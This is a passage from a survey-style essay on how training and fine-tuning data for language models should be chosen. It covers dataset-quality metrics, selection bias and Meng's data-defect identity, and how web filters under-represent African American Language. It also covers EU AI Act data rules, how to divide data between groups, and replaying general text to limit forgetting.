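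The evidence on Alpaca is mixed. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), random subsets of 1% to 15% always did worse than the full dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a random 5% did nearly as well. The two teams used different base models and training procedures, which may explain why their results disagree.

No selection method is best in every setting. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that IFD beat another method, DEITA, on a test of open-ended answers but lost to it on a test of hard reasoning. Du, Song and colleagues trained more than 1,200 small models and found that methods often did worse than random selection outside the settings they were designed for. Methods that favour hard examples needed more than 30% of the data to be competitive. Selecting for relevance worked best when the test data differed substantially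 from the training data.

### How well quality scores predict fine-tuning gains

Developers often have to choose between whole datasets before training on any of them. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 18 metrics that might help. They fine-tuned three base models separately on 8 to 14 public datasets in each of six domains: general text, mathematics, science, medicine, finance and law. They then calculated the correlation between each metric's scores and the models' benchmark results, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no linear relationship.

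The most successful metric, which Liang and colleagues designed themselves, measures how closely a dataset matches a trusted reference set from the target domain, rather than its quality or diversity. It converts both sets into embeddings and gives a higher score the closer their distributions are. Its average correlation with performance was 0.86 in mathematics, 0.77 in medicine, 0.72 in science and 0.68 in general text, but much weaker in finance and law.

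Quality metrics worked only in some domains. QuRating's score for the expertise a text requires had correlations of 0.69 in mathematics and 0.72 in science but failed in general text and medicine. Superfiltering, which uses a small model to estimate how informative an instruction is, did best in finance and was nearly useless in mathematics and science. Some metrics' correlations changed sign between domains or models, so a developer who followed them would sometimes have chosen the worse dataset.

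Diversity metrics were no more dependable. The variety of short word sequences barely correlated with performance in general text, mathematics or science, with average correlations of at most 0.08 in absolute value. A dataset can be varied and still be irrelevant to the task. Liang and colleagues list the Vendi score under quality, although it measures how dissimilar the examples are. It was useful in general text and little else.

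These results make representativeness and informativeness seem less opposed. A good fine-tuning set may represent the world poorly, but the best predictor of its usefulness was how well it represented the target domain. The makeup of the dataset pools may exaggerate this relationship. The mathematics pool contained three mathematics datasets and seven general ones, so a metric could perform well largely by separating the two kinds. The finance and law pools each had only one relevant dataset out of eight, and with eight datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant.

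Liang and colleagues also averaged the scores of individual examples to rate whole datasets. A metric that fails to rate whole datasets accurately might still help a developer choose examples within a dataset, which is what D3 and InstructDiff do. Liang and colleagues left out gradient-based influence because it takes a lot of computation and requires a known target task.

Better scoring rules may help with that narrower task. Li, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 rules for judging data, then used a subset whose scores overlapped little. The less the rules' scores overlapped, the closer the combined ratings came to those of human annotators. To keep the selection more varied, they sampled examples at random, favoring higher scores, instead of taking only the top scorers.

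A second experiment in *DataPrep-Bench* shows that adding on-topic data can lower a model's score. Liang and colleagues had twelve systems turn textbooks and other specialist sources into questions and answers, and added the results to a general instruction dataset. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 15.1 in finance when trained on the general data alone, and between 27.4 and 36.5 when the finance questions were added. In mathematics, it scored 11.7 with the general data alone, and all twelve sets of added questions lowered the score, to between 5.8 and 11.0.

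## The case for representing every affected group

In the arguments so far, the measure of data is a model's average performance on held-out web text, benchmarks or a target task. Another school of thought starts with the people the model will affect. Its supporters argue that more data does not necessarily cover more groups, because whatever process puts text on the web or patients in a hospital's records favours some people over others, and running it for longer mostly brings in more of the same people. They conclude that someone has to decide who should be in the data, and check again whenever a developer collects, filters, fine-tunes or tests. On this view, Newman-Griffis is too relaxed about both pretraining and fine-tuning.

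This approach's best-known success is in face recognition. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit found that commercial systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) recounts that companies responded by collecting more data on the affected groups, which often raised overall accuracy too.

### How much a large but selective dataset is worth

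Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the mathematical core of the argument. Suppose we want the average of some value G over a population of N people, but have records for only n of them. Let R be 1 for the people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The dataset's average is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is simply the share recorded, f = n/N. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)). The error is therefore

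$$\overline{G}_n-\overline{G}_N=\rho_{R,G}\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_G$$

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether they are in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of G. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded values are correct.

Meng applies it to the polls before the 2016 US presidential election, which together may have reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. A large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. In a tied race, a correlation this small means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered the polls, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. But the error in Trump's share of the vote is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which makes the tie look like a 47.5% to 52.5% defeat. The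 usual formula for a sample of this size gives a margin of error below 0.07 points.

To find out how many randomly chosen people would do as well, Meng sets the squared error equal to that of a random sample:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{1}{0.005^2}\approx 404$$

The 2.3 million answers are worth about 404 random ones. The formula depends on the share of the population sampled, not the number of records, so with the same correlation, a 1% sample of a country ten times as large would have ten times as many records but be worth no more. Random sampling avoids this loss because it typically keeps the correlation down to about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For the American electorate, a correlation of 0.005 is about 76 times that.

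The dataset contains no direct evidence of the problem because everyone in it has R = 1. Nobody can estimate the correlation without outside information, such as the election result. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) notes that exact weights could correct the bias, but nobody can calculate them for a web crawl, so weighting helps only partly. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review that still uses the identity, calls data quality the only one of the three factors that an analyst controls.

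A large dataset can give better estimates than a small, more representative one if it covers nearly everyone. Meng compares a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to administrative records covering 80% of the population. The records give the more accurate average unless the correlation between being included and the value being averaged is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. If the records covered only half the population, the limit would be about 13 times.

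### From averages to trained models

Training a model is a different problem from estimating an average, and Meng leaves individual predictions to a sequel. But part of the argument carries over directly, because G can be any number attached to a person, including a given model's loss on that person's data. The identity then gives the gap between the model's average loss on a dataset and its average loss on the whole population. If the people a model serves badly are less likely to be in the test set, the model will look better than it is, and collecting more test data in the same way will not help much.

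The identity also applies to the frequencies that a language model learns. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would follow "the nurse said that" with "she" as often as the text does. If the text over-represents female nurses, adding more text from the same sources will not correct that frequency.

Other predictions can be accurate even when the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose old people are half as likely as young people to appear in a dataset of drug doses. The average dose in the data will be wrong however large the dataset is. But a model that learns how the right dose depends on age can still be right about eighty-year-olds, as long as the data includes enough of them and they are typical of their age. For this purpose, the number of examples from a group matters more than the group's share of the data, and collecting more data does increase that number. The identity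 is therefore a strong argument against trusting a big test set, but a weaker one against training on a big, skewed crawl.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, raise a similar objection in a dispute over large COVID-19 surveys. They argue that Meng's correlation suits only one goal, estimating a population value at a point in time, and does not account for measurement error. A dataset that includes the right people but labels them incorrectly could still have a correlation of zero.

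*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) gives developers an upper bound on how much selection could harm a model's predictions, even when they observe only some of the factors behind selection. In tests on synthetic data and on All of Us, an American health dataset, the bound tended to be slightly less accurate when the observed factors predicted selection poorly.

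### What filters remove

Filtering after the crawl can also remove some groups' writing. C4, a filtered web corpus, leaves out every page that contains a word from a block list of mostly sexual terms. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It also removed harmless writing by and about gay and transgender people.

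Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, extended this work to 12 corpora, using a classifier to find documents in African American Language. Its share of documents was generally lower in the more strictly filtered corpora:

| Corpus | Main filtering | Share of documents in African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Relatively little | **0.18%** |
| C4 without its block list | Simple rules | 0.11% |
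| C4 | The same rules and the block list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules for language, quality and repetition | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules and a quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb plus an educational classifier | 0.0009% |

The corpora draw on different crawls, so the fairest comparison is between the two versions of C4. The block list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier labelled as African American Language. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, especially in text from social media or song lyrics.

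These figures are less precise than they look. Native speakers checked documents the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and found features of African American Language in only 45% of them. Above 0.9, the share fell to 23%. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of what the filters removed was spam. However, a separate tool that detects grammatical features, such as "he running" for "he is running", showed that the block list made all of them rarer.

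Keeping more documents in African American Language would not necessarily represent its speakers better. Deas and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to generate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. Some of the text came from companies' social media accounts.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters, two word lists and two toxicity classifiers, on sentences from Common Crawl that mention particular groups. C4's word list flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 99% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged only 8% and 0.4% of them. A list of slurs flagged cisgender mentions slightly more often than transgender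 ones. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they do not mean that the word list removes 99% of all text about Central America. Nearly all the flagged sentences about the region contained a listed sexual term, which may reflect the kind of page they came from more than the region itself. Mentions of a group also differ from text written by its members. Still, the results show that filters with similar purposes can have very different effects on who appears in a dataset, so the choice of filter is not neutral.

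The evidence on quality classifiers is more mixed. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough to get it through the filter, which puts people who write differently at a disadvantage even when they say the same things. By contrast, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers built from English ones with machine-translated text performed as well as classifiers built for each language and introduced no bias towards English-centred content. Scores did shift for languages outside the training data, so a single cut-off could still keep too much of one language and too little of another. Ranking each language separately, as the Olmo team did with topics, would avoid that.

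Much of the imbalance exists before any quality filter runs. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labels two large web corpora by region and cultural topic. Every audited combination of region and topic has some text, but some regions have more than a hundred times as much as others. 21% of the combinations have no benchmark, so a developer who chooses filters by benchmark scores would not notice if a filter removed most of the little text they have.

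### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns part of this view into law. Article 10 covers the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Its requirements match the three criteria fairly well:

| Criterion | What Article 10 requires |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | Data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom people will use the system, and take account of the place and setting of use. |
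| Informativeness | Data must be relevant to the purpose. Developers must assess whether they have enough suitable data and state what they assume the data measure. |
| Reliability | Data must be as free of errors and as complete as possible. Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean them. |

Developers must also identify gaps in the data, and look for and counter biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Act lets them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct these biases, but only under strict safeguards and when no other data would do.

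The Act does not specify what share of the data each group should have. It also allows several datasets to meet the requirements in combination, so a narrow fine-tuning set could be lawful if other data filled its gaps. Article 10 does not apply to foundation models themselves. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but this duty does not require them to include any particular group. The legal duty to represent affected groups therefore arises when someone builds a system for a particular high-risk use. According to Newman-Griffis, developers can give up some representativeness at this same stage.

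The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers therefore need the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version, to find the date that applies to them.

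### Three causes of a gap between groups

The usual remedy for poor results in a group is to collect more data from it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, show when this can work. They split the difference in error between two groups, 0 and 1, into three parts:

$$\Gamma=\left|(\overline{N}_0-\overline{N}_1)+(\overline{B}_0-\overline{B}_1)+(\overline{V}_0-\overline{V}_1)\right|$$

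N is noise, the error that even the best possible predictor would make using the recorded variables. B is bias, the error that occurs because the chosen type of model cannot fit the group's true pattern, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. V is variance, the error due to training on one limited sample rather than another.

More records reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new variables reduce noise. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for one group and 18% for another, and variance accounts for 3 points of the gap, bias for 1 and noise for 4. Collecting more records from the second group can close at most 3 of the 8 points. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, no model can equalise their errors in expectation without new information or extra bias or variance. Equalising the errors may then require worse predictions for the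 group with the lower error rate.

To estimate how much more data would help, they train models on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\gamma_a(n_a)=\alpha_a\,n_a^{-\beta_a}+\delta_a$$

The first term falls as the number of records n<sub>a</sub> grows. The second, δ<sub>a</sub>, is the bias and noise that would remain with unlimited data.

In their main example, a model predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this kind of gap by 40%, and the fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would leave a gap of 4 percentage points. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for low-earning men more often than for low-earning women, by about 8 percentage points, and the curves suggest that more data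 would not reduce this gap.

The first gap was concentrated among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, recording more detail about each manager's job would help more than adding another ten thousand rows.

In another example, where a model predicts ratings from the text of book reviews, the curves suggest that more reviews of books by women could eliminate the gap. A group's size is an unreliable guide to its error. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, error was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%.

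### Proportional, equal and best shares

If more records would help, a developer with a fixed budget still has to decide how many should come from each group. Proportional representation gives each group its share of the population. Equal representation gives every group the same number of examples. Rolf and colleagues show that neither usually gives the lowest average error. They model the error on group g as

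$$r_g=\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g$$

where n<sub>g</sub> is the number of training examples from the group and n the total from all groups. The first term is what a model can learn only from the group itself, the second is what it can learn from anyone, and the third is error that no amount of data removes.

When the total is fixed, the division between groups affects only the first term. Each group counts towards the population's average error according to its share of the population, γ<sub>g</sub>. Minimising that average gives the best share of the training set for each group:

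$$\alpha_g^{*}=\frac{(\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_{h}(\gamma_h\,\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

In an invented example, a population is 90% majority and 10% minority, and the budget is 1,000 examples. Let p be 1, and let σ² be 100 for both groups. The other two terms are the same for every division of the budget, so they are left out here.

| Division | Examples (majority / minority) | Majority error | Minority error | Population average |
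|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 / 100 | **0.11** | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 500 / 500 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.20 |
| Lowest average | 750 / 250 | 0.13 | 0.40 | **0.16** |

The division that minimises average error gives the minority two and a half times its share of the population, because each additional example from a group helps less than the one before. The 900th example from the majority improves the model much less than the 101st from the minority. Over-representing a small group can therefore serve the whole population well. A developer who cares most about the worst-served group would instead divide the data equally between the groups and accept a higher average error.

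The size of the correction depends on p, which controls how quickly additional examples become less useful. At p = 0.2, the best share for the minority would be about 14%, close to proportional. The correction also depends on how hard each group is to learn. In the invented example, if the minority's σ² were nine times the majority's, an equal split would be best.

Rolf and colleagues tested the model on five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions grouped by patients' age and book reviews grouped by genre. They kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%. Over a wide middle range, the population's average error hardly changed, though the error on each group could change considerably. Average error rose steeply only when a group nearly disappeared, for example when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the skin-lesion images. Developers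 can therefore often reduce a group's error without raising the average much, which supports deliberately choosing who is in the data.

Choosing the exact shares is much harder. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to a small pilot sample of reviews and used it to divide a larger collection between history and fantasy books. On average, the model then had a lower error on the genre it predicted less well than with proportional or equal division, and its average error was no higher. But when they repeated the pilot ten times, the recommended share of history reviews in a collection of 40,000 ranged from almost 0 to 82%.

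The formula also assumes that data from other groups never worsen a group's results. But the largest source in the skin-lesion data had 7,401 images, all of benign lesions, and removing it improved results on the other sources.

Developers who cannot collect new data can give more weight to the small group's existing examples. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when a group was almost absent. It helped less than starting with a dataset well divided among groups, since weighting adds no new examples. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* gives a compatible theoretical result, that with limited data the best weights lie between the proportions in the training set and those in the target population.

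Another option is to discard examples from the larger groups. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues note in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* that this can remove much of the dataset and requires a group label for every example. They propose removing only the examples that cause a model's failures on minority groups.

### When balance makes no difference

All of this assumes that a group's results depend on its share of the data, but Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that this is sometimes untrue in fine-tuning. They used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments labelled as toxic or not. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random part of the data. They then fine-tuned its last layer on 11 sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in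 steps of ten percentage points.

Changing a group's share of the fine-tuning data changed a model's accuracy on that group by anywhere from zero to about 14 points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether all or none of its fine-tuning images came from them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

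Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why a group might benefit more from a larger share of the fine-tuning data: it was rare in pretraining, the pretrained model did badly on it, or its labels were unbalanced. None of these predicted the results consistently. For example, X-rays of patients with medical devices such as tubes made up less than 20% of the pretraining data, but increasing their share in fine-tuning did not improve results on them.

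They propose the latent separation hypothesis instead. Fine-tuning the last layer means learning to read the answer from the embedding that the pretrained model gives each input, also called its latent representation. If the model represents healthy men and healthy women in the same way, and ill men and ill women in the same way, then whatever the last layer learns from men will also work for women. If it represents them differently, the last layer has to learn each group separately. To measure separation, they take examples with the same label and calculate the total variation distance between the groups' representations:

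$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_S|\mu(S)-\nu(S)|$$

Here μ and ν are the two groups' distributions, and S is any set of possible representations. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to the same set, so it is 0 for identical groups and 1 for groups that never overlap. If the distance is at most ε, then for two models whose fine-tuning sets differ only in the groups' shares,

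$$|\text{Acc}'(a)-\text{Acc}''(a)|\le 2\varepsilon+|\text{Acc}'-\text{Acc}''|$$

where Acc(a) is accuracy on group a and Acc is overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01 and the two models' overall accuracies differ by half a point, accuracy on the group can differ by at most 2.5 points. The guarantee is safe when accuracy gives each label equal weight, as it does in the experiments. With ordinary accuracy, it could fail if illness were much more common in one group than in the other. It also works in one direction only, because high separation does not guarantee that balance will matter.

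In the clearest example, a model had to tell odd digits from even ones. It represented red and green digits almost identically, so it could learn from one colour and work on the other. It separated digits above and below five about twice as much, and its accuracy on either of these groups dropped sharply as that group's share of the training data fell. In the three real datasets, separation also correlated with sensitivity to a group's share. The correlation persisted when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.93 and effects up to ten times as large.

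They also tested for a causal link by training a model to separate the groups less. Separation fell by about 13%. Raising a group's share from 0 to 100% had changed accuracy by about 1 point, but after this training it changed accuracy by roughly 0. Because the original effect was so small, this is only weak evidence of causation.

In a case study closer to how hospitals would use a foundation model, Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pretrained on more than a million images. Both models separated images most strongly by technical features, such as the angle of the X-ray, and less by age, then ethnicity, then gender. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

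The result partly supports this view and partly counts against it. An arbitrary mix of X-ray angles made the models worse, which is a reason to design the data. But the groups that mattered most were technical ones that a list of protected characteristics would omit, and a developer who spent the whole budget on balancing gender would have gained little. In most of the experiments, the model had also seen the group earlier, and only the fine-tuning data lacked it. The result does not establish whether later data can undo a bias that the model acquired in pretraining.

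Alloula and colleagues studied only yes-or-no tasks and pairs of groups, some as coarse as white and non-white patients. A model insensitive to the balance between those two groups might still be sensitive to a particular ethnic group's share of the training data. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. The distance is also hard to estimate for small groups, for which estimates tend to be too high, and the smallest group in the skin-lesion data had 60 images.

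Test data need separate treatment, because a developer can find out whether a group gets worse results only if the test set includes enough of its members. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a proportional test set of 1,000 people contains 20 of its members. If the measured error rate for those 20 is 20%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. With 200 members, it would be under 6. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that audits with fixed thresholds often raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones, and recommends statistical tests that account for each group's size. Over-sampling small groups in the test set makes these tests more likely to detect real gaps. Developers can still estimate the overall error rate with Neyman's weighting, which counts each group's results in proportion to its share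 of the population.

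## Whether fine-tuning still needs broad data

Fairness between groups is one reason to keep fine-tuning data broad. Another is that a model may learn the target task better if it keeps seeing general text. That would count against Newman-Griffis's second claim. If fine-tuning works by trading breadth for relevance, then adding ordinary web pages to a legal fine-tuning set should make the model worse at law, because each page takes the place of a legal text. Developers call this practice replay, and most have used it to protect the model's other abilities rather than to improve the target task.

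### Overfitting and forgetting

Training on narrow data causes two problems, overfitting and forgetting. Overfitting means the model memorises the target examples, so its loss on held-out text from the same domain falls for a while and then rises. Forgetting means the model gets worse at everything else, so its loss on general text rises. A developer can limit overfitting by stopping training when the held-out target loss is lowest, but the model may already have forgotten a great deal by then, and tests on the target domain would not show this.

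Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured both costs in 1,500 training runs. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from one of 12 domains, with general text making up 0 to 5% of the mix. The general loss after fine-tuning closely followed the formula

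$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^{0}+A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here 𝓛<sup>0</sup> is the general loss before fine-tuning, D<sub>ft</sub> the number of target tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of general text. The other letters are constants fitted to each domain. Forgetting decreases with model size and increases with the amount of target data. With more target data, the model trains for longer before its target loss reaches its minimum, so it moves further from its initial state.

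Replay divides the middle term by (1 + Bp)<sup>α</sup>. With 1% general text, this factor is about 28 for a set of mathematics exercises and about 2 for Wikipedia. For a model with 109 million parameters and 3 million target tokens, the fitted constants give a middle term of 0.31 for the exercises and 0.06 for Wikipedia. Replay reduces these to about 0.01 and 0.03. The popular advice that 1% is enough therefore works best for domains unlike the web, which also need replay most. E, about 0.05, remains even with replay because fine-tuning restarts at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

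Replay hardly changed the loss on the target domain. When Bethune and colleagues had only 900,000 tokens of company emails to train on, mixing in a little general text lowered the target loss slightly, while a larger share raised it again. The replayed text also has to be varied. When they drew it from a very small pool, long fine-tuning runs repeated it so often that the model overfitted to the replayed text too.

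The exact make-up of the replayed data may matter less. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) tests replay on models that predict the forces between atoms. For a lithium battery electrolyte, it compares three replay sets: structures with the same chemical elements, 10,000 structures chosen at random, and the two combined. All three gave similar accuracy on both the new task and the old data.

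### How much fine-tuned models forget

Even the small sets that work so well for their target task can make a model worse at other tasks. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, the set of worked mathematics solutions, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The model's scores fell in all 14 subject areas, including mathematics, where the drop was 0.89%. The smallest drop was 0.12%, in business, and the largest was 11.97%, in engineering.

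When a fine-tuned model loses older abilities, the training settings may be partly responsible, not just the data. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compares learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples behind each update) for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a suite of older abilities. A developer who looked only at the new task's score would have chosen the setting that did more damage to the older abilities, even though the difference on the new task was just one question on a 97-question test.

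In the same study, a model trained on science questions and then on tool use learned to use tools and kept nearly all its science ability without any replay, when the second stage used gentler settings. Much of the forgetting in earlier work may therefore come from choosing settings only for performance on the new task.

Lower learning rates are not always safer, however. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base did worse at the lower of two rates after one pass over reasoning examples. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 61.8% to 69.3% at the higher rate but fell to 58.6% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate raised MMLU-Pro to 69.4% but left instruction following at 41.6%. A single pass at the lower rate may have left the model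 partway through learning a new way of answering.

Average scores can also hide forgetting. If a model loses eight correct answers out of a hundred and gains eight others, its accuracy stays the same. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counts losses and gains separately and finds moderate forgetting when developers continue pretraining on a single domain. Merging the parameters of different versions of a model, a common remedy, did not reliably help. *CapTrack* (2026) adds that most studies of forgetting test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use, so finding no forgetting on a few benchmarks is weak evidence that a model has kept its other abilities.

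### When replay improves the target task

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) challenge the idea that replay only protects against forgetting. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, including only 4 million distinct tokens from the target domain. The general text came from C4, and the target text came from Flan (instructions with answers), FineMath (mathematical text) or StarCoder (computer code). Their baseline model saw all the general text first and then only target text, repeated as often as was useful. They then mixed fresh general text into the second stage and shortened the first stage to keep the total amount of training the same.

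They measure the benefit as data efficiency. They first train a reference model on between 4 and 64 million target tokens and fit a curve for its loss, L̂(D) = aD<sup>b</sup> + c. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of target tokens that the reference would need to reach any particular loss. The efficiency of a new method S<sub>2</sub> relative to an old one S<sub>1</sub> is then

$$\frac{\hat{\mathcal{L}}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{L}(S_2)\big)}{\hat{\mathcal{L}}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{L}(S_1)\big)}$$

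If the reference needed 6 million tokens to match the old method and 9 million to match the new one, the result would be 1.5, meaning that the old method would need about 1.5 times as much target data to do as well as the new one.

| Target domain | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Mid-training with replay and some target data moved earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | **1.87** | **2.06** | **4.80** |
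| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The abstract lists the largest gains as 1.87 and 2.06 without naming a domain. A figure caption attributes both to FineMath, but the results sections attribute them to Flan, and a later calculation in the paper works only if 2.06 is the Flan gain.

The first column compares replay with ordinary fine-tuning, and the other two compare it with a stronger baseline that uses a single learning-rate schedule throughout training. Switching to that baseline already raised efficiency by 2.77 times for Flan, 6.37 for FineMath and 9.92 for StarCoder, much more than replay added. Few developers can make this switch, because it requires the pretrained model from before its learning rate fell.

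Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons for the benefit. The loss jumps during the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may soften the jump or give the model more time to recover. Replay may also reduce overfitting. In a simple regression with few target points, the fitted line follows their noise, and adding points from a related, larger dataset reduces this effect. If the second explanation is right, a page about gardening can help a model learn mathematics by limiting how closely it fits a few mathematical pages. Scoring examples one at a time would not detect this benefit.

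Replaying some general text during fine-tuning makes the whole mixture more useful for the target task, even though that text is less like the target, so relevance and breadth do not simply trade off. Breadth here means a range of subjects. These experiments did not measure whether replay improves results for small groups of people.

Replaying too much general text did harm in every domain, and the best share lay somewhere in the middle. The harm began at a lower share for code than for the other domains, probably because C4 excludes code. Replay also stopped helping once the model had seen enough target data earlier. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the StarCoder tokens into the first stage, replay no longer lowered the loss and sometimes raised it.

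They then tried replay on existing models with 8 billion parameters, using public datasets to stand in for Llama's unreleased training data. For web navigation, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on recorded human demonstrations. Accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and adding general instruction data raised it by up to 4.5%. The general data helped more than demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. They scored the model offline, against recordings, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents on live websites.

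Basque makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl. Replaying mostly English web text while training Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million Basque tokens raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. These gains are smaller than the efficiency figures might suggest, but they contradict the prediction that general data must hurt the target task. Replay requires more compute when a developer keeps all the target data. If half the examples are general, fine-tuning takes twice as many steps.

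### Mixing domain data into pretraining

A developer can also address this problem by adding the fine-tuning data to pretraining, rather than adding general data to fine-tuning. In March 2026, researchers at a company that sells data curation published a test of this approach, which they call specialised pretraining. The company has a commercial interest in persuading customers to prepare their own pretraining data, so the details of the test matter.

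They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly from Dolma, a general corpus. Three domains supplied about 300 million tokens each: symbolic music, chemistry and formal mathematical proofs. Domain text made up between 0 and 5% of pretraining, so the models often saw it many times. The number of passes is the total number of training tokens times the domain's share, divided by the size of the domain dataset:

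$$\frac{200\text{ billion}\times 0.05}{300\text{ million}}\approx 33$$

A 2% share would mean about 13 passes. Every model, including the baseline trained only on general text, then went through ordinary fine-tuning on the domain data. The researchers stopped each run when its held-out loss was lowest.

| Domain | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed |
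|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | **2.0%** | **1.75 times** | 81% |
| Formal proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | **133%** |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

For music, a saving of 1.75 times means early mixing reached the baseline's final result after about 114 billion pretraining tokens instead of 200 billion. The last column compares the 1-billion-parameter model with a baseline model three times its size, and the smaller model did better only on proofs.

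The models with early domain data also forgot less. They began fine-tuning with a lower domain loss, so they had less to learn and stayed closer to their starting point. Including up to 5% domain text in pretraining barely affected their general loss, but 10% noticeably raised it.

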